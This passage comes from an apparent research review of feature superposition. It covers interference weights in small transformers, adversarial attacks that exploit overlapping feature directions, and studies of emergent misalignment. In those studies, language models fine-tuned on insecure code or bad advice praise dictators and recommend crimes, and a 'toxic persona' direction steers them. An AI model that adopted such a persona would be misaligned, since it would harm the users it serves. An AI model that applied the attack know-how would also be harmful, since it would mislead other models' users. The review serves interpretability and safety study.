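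Real interference also comes from many small overlaps rather than an even mixture of two features. If the fitted formula held for a disturbance spread evenly over 100 feature directions, then with an exponent of 2.3 the disturbance could be only about 35% longer than one along a single direction before the plateau ended. If each direction had a fully separate threshold, it could be ten times as long. No experiment has tested such broad mixtures of candidate features. The published exponents are also based on median responses over 30 texts, so a rare input with an unusually small margin would barely affect them.

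## Interference in the weights of a small language model

Perturbation tests show how a model responds when researchers disturb its activations, but not which of its own connections cause interference. Researchers have examined the weights to find those connections. Because the weights are the same for every input, this approach can also find connections that have no effect on ordinary text.

### Virtual weights

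Units in earlier layers of a transformer affect units in later layers through the residual stream. Suppose an early unit adds a vector v, scaled by the unit's activation, to the stream, and a later unit takes the inner product of the stream with a vector r. The early unit then changes the later unit's input by its activation times r · v. The number r · v is the *virtual weight* between the two units. The model does not store this number, but it can be computed from the stored weights. The units can be features, input tokens or the scores of possible next tokens.

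In the plain readout of a feature, r is the feature's own direction, so the virtual weights are that direction's overlaps with the other features. Units that combine several features also have unwanted connections. Suppose a unit should respond to features A and B with a weight of 1 each, and r is the sum of their directions. Its virtual weight from an unrelated feature C is the sum of C's overlaps with A and B. In 256 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 0.06, so the weight from C is typically about 0.09 instead of 0.

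A better choice of vectors can remove some of these connections but not all. A table of virtual weights between m features and m later units has m² entries, but at most d of its rows are independent. If m is much larger than d, it generally cannot match the desired table, which is mostly zeros. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes how the unwanted entries arise. An intended connection of weight 1 from A to B also creates a connection from C to D, whose weight is the overlap of A and C multiplied by the overlap of B and D. If both overlaps are 0.1, the unwanted weight is 0.01. If the two connections start from the same feature, it is 0.1.

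### Interference weights in toy networks

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, first looked for these unwanted connections in a network of the 2022 design, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the intended connections were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted connections in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

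The second network passed 128 inputs through 16 dimensions and had to compute outputs that each depended on a few inputs. Only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections should have been nonzero. Some unwanted connections were as large as intended ones, so no size threshold could separate the two groups. Earlier work had found the same overlap in a one-layer language model.

Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of an *interference weight*:

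- The difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, which is roughly the weight that would work best if every connection could be set separately.
- A weight whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.7, then 0.2 of the weight is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss.

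Compressed sensing could recover the ideal weights only if the network's weights were a sum of contributions from the ideal ones. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 does this, whereas adding the two contributions would give a weight of 4.

They describe all their results as preliminary and held with low confidence. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the second network with one small change and trained a method to rank its virtual weights by importance. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the weights were harmful. They point out that removing one weight at a time, as the second definition requires, misses effects that several weights have together.

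### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. For the MLP block they fitted a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates the block using 4,096 features, few of which should be active at once. A correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly.

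The expanded model contains every virtual weight between inputs, features and next-token scores. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. The model's attention block has four parts, called heads, each with its own set of connections.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to next-token score, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 |
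| Input to next-token score, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to input, setting how strongly one token attends to another | 104.9 |

The weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so they cannot all vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to next-token scores all come from about 2.1 million parameters.

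### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. *Effectiveness* is how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the weight is removed, whether or not they improve. For a weight w that leads to the score of one token, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is almost always very improbable when its source is active.

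*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, and it is negative for a harmful weight. On a single token, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the target is the token that actually comes next

Both measures are in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms. The model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.4% for the correct token. Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats.

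Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that do not lead directly to a score, and a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they measured helpfulness on samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### The token "IN"

In one example, the model's input ends at the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

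The model nevertheless handles the word correctly, because each token's final score is the sum of its scores from three paths. The direct path, which includes the effect of the token's position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the path through the MLP block to "ATION". "E" doesn't rank first on any path, but it scores fairly high on all three, so it has the highest total.

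The following invented scores show how the other paths can outweigh a large direct weight:

| Path | "E" | "utions" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 3 |
| Attention | 2 | −2 |
| MLP block | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | −1 |

Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the total, so "E" is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely as "utions". If "E" has a probability of 0.5, "utions" has about 0.0005. If we treat each direct score as the contribution of a single weight, the formula gives an effectiveness on this token of 0.5 for the weight to "E" and 0.002 for the larger weight to "utions". Removing the weight to "E" would raise the loss by about 1.4 nats, while removing the weight to "utions" would lower it by only 0.0004.

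In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It is certain to be harmful on the training data, because the second part of the helpfulness formula never applies and the first part is always negative for a positive weight. When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible upper-case continuations.

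This example does not depend on any estimate of the model's features, since it involves only an input token and an output token.

### Large weights and important weights

The model has both helpful and harmful weights of every size. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful.

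Large weights can also cancel one another. One feature responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. But positions also affect the feature through attention by almost exactly the opposite amount, so the two effects sum to a nearly constant value. The negative weights from other whitespace characters are more informative, because they stop the feature from activating on those characters when attention signals the right kind of code.

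A weight's effectiveness is a better guide than its size to whether it is helpful or harmful, particularly among the most effective weights. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range, and the least effective weights made almost no difference either way.

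Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase in loss of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.07 nats lowers it by about 7%. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about the number of parameters in the original model, damaged the model badly.

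Only some of the remaining weights are interference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 13% had no effect. Many of the rest were too close to zero to classify with confidence. On ordinary text, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit.

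### Limits of the evidence

The model has only one layer, so it cannot show how interference builds up from layer to layer, which was the main difficulty in the proofs and the hand-built network. Random directions in its 256 dimensions also typically overlap four times as much as in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have shrunk some of its harmful weights.

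The results also depend on the units that the virtual weights connect. Several of the transcoder's features responded to unrelated things, and the attention heads probably combined several functions too. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would need fewer connections, for instance if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech. In that case, some of the 331 million weights could be fragments of a simpler rule.

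### Dormant connections and unfamiliar inputs

These results suggest one way rare failures could arise, although the weight studies did not test it. A connection may be harmless only because its source and target never matter on the same training input. An unfamiliar input could make both matter at once, and the connection would then use up part of the target's interference budget.

The invented scores for "IN" illustrate the danger. If an unusual input made the attention and MLP paths add equally to the scores for "E" and "utions", only the direct scores of 2 and 3 would separate them, and "utions" would be 2.7 times as likely as "E".

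Training does little to remove such a connection. If a target never follows a source, the gradient on the weight between them is proportional to the average of s · p, which is close to zero when other paths already keep the target improbable. The model cannot set its virtual weights independently, so even this small gradient competes with the gradients from useful connections that depend on the same stored numbers.

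Averages over training data would not reveal the problem either. Suppose a weight raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a billion. Its average harm is 10⁻⁸ nats, less than the about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats that the average virtual weight contributes to the model's performance. A sample of 537 million tokens would probably not contain an example. Estimating how often such outputs occur therefore requires methods that do not rely on finding them in a sample.

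Some measures that take less compute hide dormant connections because they multiply each virtual weight by how strongly its source and target are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that one such measure can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset. Turner and colleagues also report that in a larger Anthropic model, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This shows that unused connections are common, but not that they are dangerous. Many of these pairs may never be active together, and a connection that does become active causes an error only if it exceeds the target's margin, alone or together with other interference.

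In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into small components. They trained the components so that those unimportant for a given input could be removed in any combination without changing the output. Shi and colleagues report that a deliberate search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The test removed components instead of activating dormant ones, but it shows that parts of a model that seem unimportant can matter a great deal in particular combinations.

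Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than the connections that training favoured, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. The claim is most plausible for harmful behaviour that a model has learned, since such behaviour should depend mainly on connections that lowered the training loss. It is less reassuring about accidental failures on unusual inputs, or about inputs designed to make many small connections act together.

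## Attack experiments that add up interference

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. For example, if someone makes tiny changes to many pixels in a photograph of a truck, people still see a truck, but the network classifies it as a car. Researchers have known of such inputs for over a decade and still disagree about the cause, but one possible cause is interference. Small overlaps mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could choose an input on which they all add up.

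### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an attacker can change the value of every feature directly, as in toy models whose inputs are the features themselves. The target is the readout of feature j. The attacker changes each of the other features, about m in all, by the same small amount δ, some up and some down. The readout then changes by

δ · Σ sᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 if feature i goes up and −1 if it goes down. If the directions are random, each overlap is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

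If the signs are random, the terms partly cancel and the total is typically about δ·√(m/d). If each sign matches the sign of its overlap, every term is positive and the total is about 0.8·δ·m/√d, because the average size of a mean-zero normal quantity is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Matching the signs therefore multiplies the total by about 0.8√m.

For d = 4,000 and m = 100,000, that factor is about 250. Changing every feature by just 0.0004 with aligned signs shifts the readout by 0.5, which uses up the whole interference budget of the earlier example. The same changes with random signs typically shift it by 0.002. (If features could not go below zero, the attacker could use only about half of the overlaps and would need changes of 0.0008.)

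The attack works because its input is not sparse. The earlier misfire rate of one in a trillion was calculated for 20 active features, but here all 100,000 are slightly active. Setting small feature values to zero before the network adds them together would completely prevent the attack.

### Why the argument is harder outside toy models

The derivation measures the attack's size by how much the inputs change. If size is measured by how much the activations change instead, overlap gives the attacker no advantage, because a disturbance of length 0.5 along a feature's direction shifts that feature's readout by 0.5 whether or not other features overlap it.

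In the toy model, overlap lets a small input change produce a large activation change. The most effective input change of a given length alters each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. In the example, such a change of length 0.1 moves the activations by about 0.5. Without overlap, the attacker would have to change the target feature itself by 0.5.

In a real network, the inputs are pixels or tokens, and an attacker cannot set each feature separately. The layers before the readout determine how far a change in the pixels moves the activations, and they can amplify it even if no features overlap. The factor of 0.8√m also arises without overlap. For example, a linear detector for a single feature has no overlap, but if its weights are normally distributed and it takes the 3,072 values of a small colour image as input, it is about 44 times as sensitive to aligned pixel changes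 as to random ones.

### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues were the first to observe the effect, in their 2022 toy networks. They limited the length of each attack to a tenth of the average input's length. Following the slope of the error to find attacks worked badly, because with very sparse features the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, and the slope is then zero too. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and used the most harmful one.

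Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The calculation above may explain this, since the largest squared error that an attack of fixed length can cause on one readout grows roughly in proportion to m/d. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because convincing theories that did not involve it already existed.

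Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying the share of features present in each input from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. When they calculated attacks as in the 2022 experiment, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

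Sparsity also changes the test inputs, which confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make sparse networks look less vulnerable, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass on an attack. Contrary to the trend, vulnerability to gradient-based attacks dropped sharply when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

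They also reversed the experiment with *adversarial training*, in which a network trains on attacked inputs paired with the right answers. This reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the two networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but removing superposition completely required attack vectors 80% as long as the input vectors.

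### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

If overlap determines which attacks work, those attacks should be predictable from the feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a toy classifier. Each input contained evidence for several classes. The network compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then had to name the class with the most evidence. Because they knew this rule, they could check that an attack changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

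For an attack that turns class A into class B, the most effective change to a piece of evidence is proportional to

vᵢ · (v_B − v_A)

where vᵢ is the direction of the class that the evidence supports. Three classes in a plane show how much the arrangement matters. Let A point along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1). If a third class points along (1, 1)/√2, the product is zero, so the attack leaves its evidence alone. If the third class points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the product is −1.4, and the attack changes its evidence more than that of A or B. Both arrangements squeeze three classes into two dimensions, so the degree of compression alone does not determine the attack.

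The attacks found by search pointed close to the predicted direction, with a cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the score difference between the two classes, which the search follows, even when there is no overlap.

Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In a related test with five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with 20. With two dimensions, it fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. Having more classes probably explains a small part of these drops, since it makes close decisions more common. Even with one dimension per class, accuracy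 was lower for five classes (92.0%) than for two (98.7%).

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues explain this through geometry. If the directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, both networks have the same overlaps between directions and the same best attack.

They tested the explanation by changing which pieces of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. When the evidence was unrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all classes in a circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

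These rates come from toy networks. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch, the networks also learned similar overlaps between classes each time. But when the researchers started from a network pretrained on over 14 million images, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time, so overlaps in the final layer could not explain attack transfer between such networks.

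### Overlap in image classifiers

For the vision transformers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and treated each class as a feature. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with the direction of the attack. They left out the original and target classes, for which the two measures would have agreed by design.

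In one attack that caused a truck to be classified as a car, the pixel changes also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives results for ten classes, with attacks that changed each pixel by less than 1% of its range. "Corrupted" images have ordinary defects such as blur or noise.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
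|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation shows that overlap affects an attack's side effects, but not that overlap makes the attack possible. Class scores are inner products of the activations with the class directions, so any attack that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" must also change the scores of classes whose directions overlap with that movement.

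Accuracy under attack, shown in the last column, barely improved even though the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten. The attacks overturned about 80% of the correct answers at the narrowest width and about 85% at the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that low capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability, since accuracy on corrupted images rose along with accuracy on clean ones. But most of the vulnerability also remained after most of the overlap between classes had gone. Overlap among features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment did not measure it.

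Networks can also develop this overlap without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that a vision transformer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### What adversarial training does to the features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in real networks as well. Gorton and Lewis tested this on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure of superposition. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

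Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Shi and colleagues object that Gorton and Lewis did not test for other influences on the autoencoder's error. For example, activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, however many features they contain.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different result. They also start with a sparse autoencoder, and calculate each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The *effective number of features* is then

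F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the activation is spread. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference. A layer with fewer than F neurons then compresses them with some loss, and F/d measures its superposition.

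On toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. However, it depends on how active the directions are, not on how much they overlap, so two layers with the same F could have very different interference.

Adversarial training changed F in both directions, depending on how hard the task was and how large the network was:

- On simple image tasks with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
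- Networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task. Those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.
- In ResNet18, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. The rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to give up features. That could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten. Some results remain unexplained, such as cases in which mild adversarial training raised F but stronger training lowered it.

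These results refute the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features, but they are consistent with the idea that attacks exploit overlap. A network could store more features and arrange them so that fewer of the overlaps are useful to an attacker. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training often improved robustness by more than would be expected from the drop in features per dimension.

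### Unrelated features in language models

Language models are harder to test because text cannot change by tiny amounts. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of features with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions. One pair consisted of a feature for places and a feature for data types in programming languages.

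Adding one feature's direction to the activations made words associated with the other feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. This much follows almost directly from the overlap.

Whether these overlaps matter in other models is less obvious. Gong and colleagues collected words that strongly activated the overlapping features in the small models and placed them before prompts given to three larger models. They counted how often words of the target type entered the 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows the difference from random words in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

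| Target type | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | +2.5* | +2.1* | +3.7* |
| Number | +1.3* | +2.8* | +1.8* |
| Science | +2.1* | +0.3 | +6.0* |
| Person | +2.3* | +0.3 | +2.3* |
| Animal | +1.9* | +2.6* | +1.4* |
| Emotion | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5* |
| Colour | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Time | −0.4 | +1.5* | −0.8 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the effect carries over for locations, numbers and science, but not strongly for the other five types. Even the significant effects are small. For locations in the 70B model, the success rate was 28.2%, compared with 24.5% for random words.

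The division between the types is also less clear than this suggests. Animals showed a gain in all three larger models, but in the two small models, where Gong and colleagues had measured the overlaps, the selected words did slightly worse than random ones. Numbers showed no significant gain in either small model, and science terms showed one only in GPT-2 Small. Locations were the only type with a significant gain in all five models.

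The features in each pair may also be related. Gong and colleagues counted an overlap above 0.3 in GPT-2 Small as high, but two random directions in its 768 dimensions would typically overlap by only 0.04. Packing many features into a small space is unlikely to produce overlaps this large by chance. They suggest that something in the training text brought the features together, or that the autoencoder split one feature into several.

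One pair, for instance, combines playing cards with studies in economics, probably because of an author named Card. At least one of two language models classified 27.7% of the 459,229 pairs found in both small models as plausibly connected. In a separate test, a language model compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and picked the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time. Models trained on similar text could share such connections whether or not they have too few dimensions.

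### Explanations that do not need superposition

Stevinson and colleagues review several older theories of adversarial examples. One is that networks behave almost linearly, so many small input changes add up, as in the detector with 3,072 inputs. Another is that networks are vulnerable because of the position and shape of the boundaries between classes, which can pass very close to ordinary inputs.

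A third theory is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that tiny changes can reverse. The evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues attacked images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a new network on the result. The new network still classified ordinary images correctly, so the attacks must have added patterns that are typical of the target class. Gorton and Lewis reply that this result is also expected under superposition if attacks work by activating a combination of useful features that overlap with the target.

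The theories are compatible, since a nearly linear network lets small changes add up and the overlaps can determine which changes are most effective. The experiments with toy networks show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, because in Stevinson and colleagues' classifier, attacks appeared when the classes had to overlap and disappeared when they did not. Superposition is not necessary, however, since the linear detector is vulnerable without it. Stevinson and colleagues make the same distinction and expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may be overlap in a network that is short of dimensions and something else in another.

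Nobody knows how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability to attack comes from overlap among their features. To measure it, researchers would have to reduce the overlap in a trained network without changing anything else, and then repeat the attacks. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, so they could only test the reverse direction, by making ResNet18 more robust and looking for signs of less superposition.

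## Misbehaviour in language models attributed to overlapping features

Researchers have also blamed overlapping features for several failures of language models that occur without an attacker. As with attacks, the ideal test would change only the overlap. Three questions help to compare the reported cases:

- Did anyone measure the overlap between the features involved?
- Did anyone change the overlap and observe a change in the behaviour?
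- Does another explanation fit the evidence equally well?

Training can place related features, such as "December" and "Christmas", in overlapping directions, and might do so even in a model with enough dimensions to keep them separate. Measuring an overlap is therefore not enough to show random interference between unrelated features.

### Emergent misalignment as spillover

In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, or trained them further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training on bad examples is known as *emergent misalignment*. Its measured rate depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers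 in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a broader set of 48.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the effect to overlap. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activations by an amount α along v_c, the direction of a feature for insecure code. The readout of a feature for toxic language, with direction v_t, then changes by

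v_t · (αv_c) = α(v_t · v_c)

In *gradient spillover*, training that strengthens one feature also raises the readouts of features that overlap with it. If the overlap between the code and toxic features is 0.2, strengthening the code feature by 1 raises the toxic readout by 0.2, which is two fifths of the interference budget in the earlier example with 20 active features. Spillover during training could therefore leave the finished model much closer to a misfire.

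The formula describes a single push at a single layer. But fine-tuning consists of many weight changes that together lower the loss, and later changes could undo the spillover if a stronger toxic feature made insecure code harder to predict. The argument also does not depend on why the two directions overlap, so it applies equally to related features in a layer with dimensions to spare.

### How close the features are

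Minegishi and colleagues measured the overlap using released sparse autoencoders for five open models. For each model, they selected the 100 features whose activity best distinguished insecure code from secure code, 100 that indicated secure code, and 100 that indicated toxic text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the code features and the toxic features.

The table adds a baseline for comparison. The largest of 100 overlaps with random directions averages about 2.5/√d.

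| Model | Secure code and toxic text | Insecure code and toxic text | Random directions (calculated) | Misaligned answers after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 0.052 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0.037 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 0.039 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 0.047 | 81 |

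Features for secure code are about as close to toxic features as random directions would be, at least in the first four models. Features for insecure code are roughly four to eight times as close as chance predicts. A shortage of dimensions would not produce such large overlaps by accident, let alone between the same two topics in five models. Minegishi and colleagues themselves suggest a cause in the training text: people who discuss insecure code in online forums often use emotional or offensive language. (If the lists of code and toxic features had members in common, that would also raise the average, since a feature has a cosine of 1 with itself. Sixteen shared features out of 100 would be enough to raise it from 0.05 to 0.2.)

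The distances only partly predict the behaviour. Among the three Gemma models, those with closer features gave more misaligned answers. But Llama, whose features were the closest of all, gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Across all five models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.03, though five models are too few to establish much. Gemma 2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after training on *secure* code, even though the features for secure code were no closer to toxic features than chance. The results across topics in that model fit the theory better. Features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were even closer to toxic features, at 0.25 to 0.28, and training on such advice produced between 297 and 419 misaligned answers.

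### Removing the nearest training examples

Minegishi and colleagues then used the distances to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose features were closest to toxic ones, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half instead reduced the number to 84.

After filtering, the model predicted insecure code about as well as one trained after random removal, so the filter did not work simply by preventing the model from learning such code. But the filter changed the training examples, not the overlap between features. A language model that judged the examples by their content did almost as well, with 59 misaligned answers, so the experiment does not show that geometry matters beyond the examples' content. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational"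 and say the missing test is to move the features closer together or further apart and see whether misalignment follows.

### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offer a competing explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding its direction to the activations. The ten with the strongest effect on misalignment included several for sarcasm and one, which they called the "toxic persona", that responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

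Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain or a cynic, so strengthening such a persona lowers the loss on a dataset of bad advice. The persona also affects the model's other answers, so the harmful behaviour spreads.

The spillover and persona explanations differ on why the toxic feature grows stronger. Under spillover, it grows stronger as a by-product of training that strengthens a nearby feature. Under the persona account, training strengthens the toxic feature because that feature helps to predict the data, and this would happen even if it were perpendicular to every feature for insecure code.

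In the original experiments, most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The code had barely changed, so spillover from the code features alone should have been similar. The persona account explains the difference, because a teacher has an innocent reason to write insecure code. However, Nadaf did not see this difference in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

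Wang and colleagues also detected a stronger toxic persona feature when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. One would expect this if the behaviour has a margin, so that it changes only once the feature reaches a threshold, whatever pushes the feature there.

### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf tested the persona account by having Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four topics, he kept the four directions that best captured this difference. The sets for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would, so the model represented the speaker's character in much the same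 way across topics.

He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the distance measurements, but it concerns the persona directions themselves, not their overlap with other features. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. All the results come from one model.

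Two of Nadaf's other results bear on spillover more directly:

- He prevented the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. If training strengthened the persona by writing along those directions directly, as in the simple gradient argument, this should have reduced misalignment. The rate stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, so the change must have taken a less direct route.
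- Harmless fine-tuning data on four topics raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers almost as much as harmful data did, by 115 nats compared with 128. Yet only 1.0% of the answers that the model then wrote were misaligned, compared with 26.9% after harmful training. Fine-tuning clearly disturbs unrelated behaviour, but most of that disturbance does not cause misalignment.

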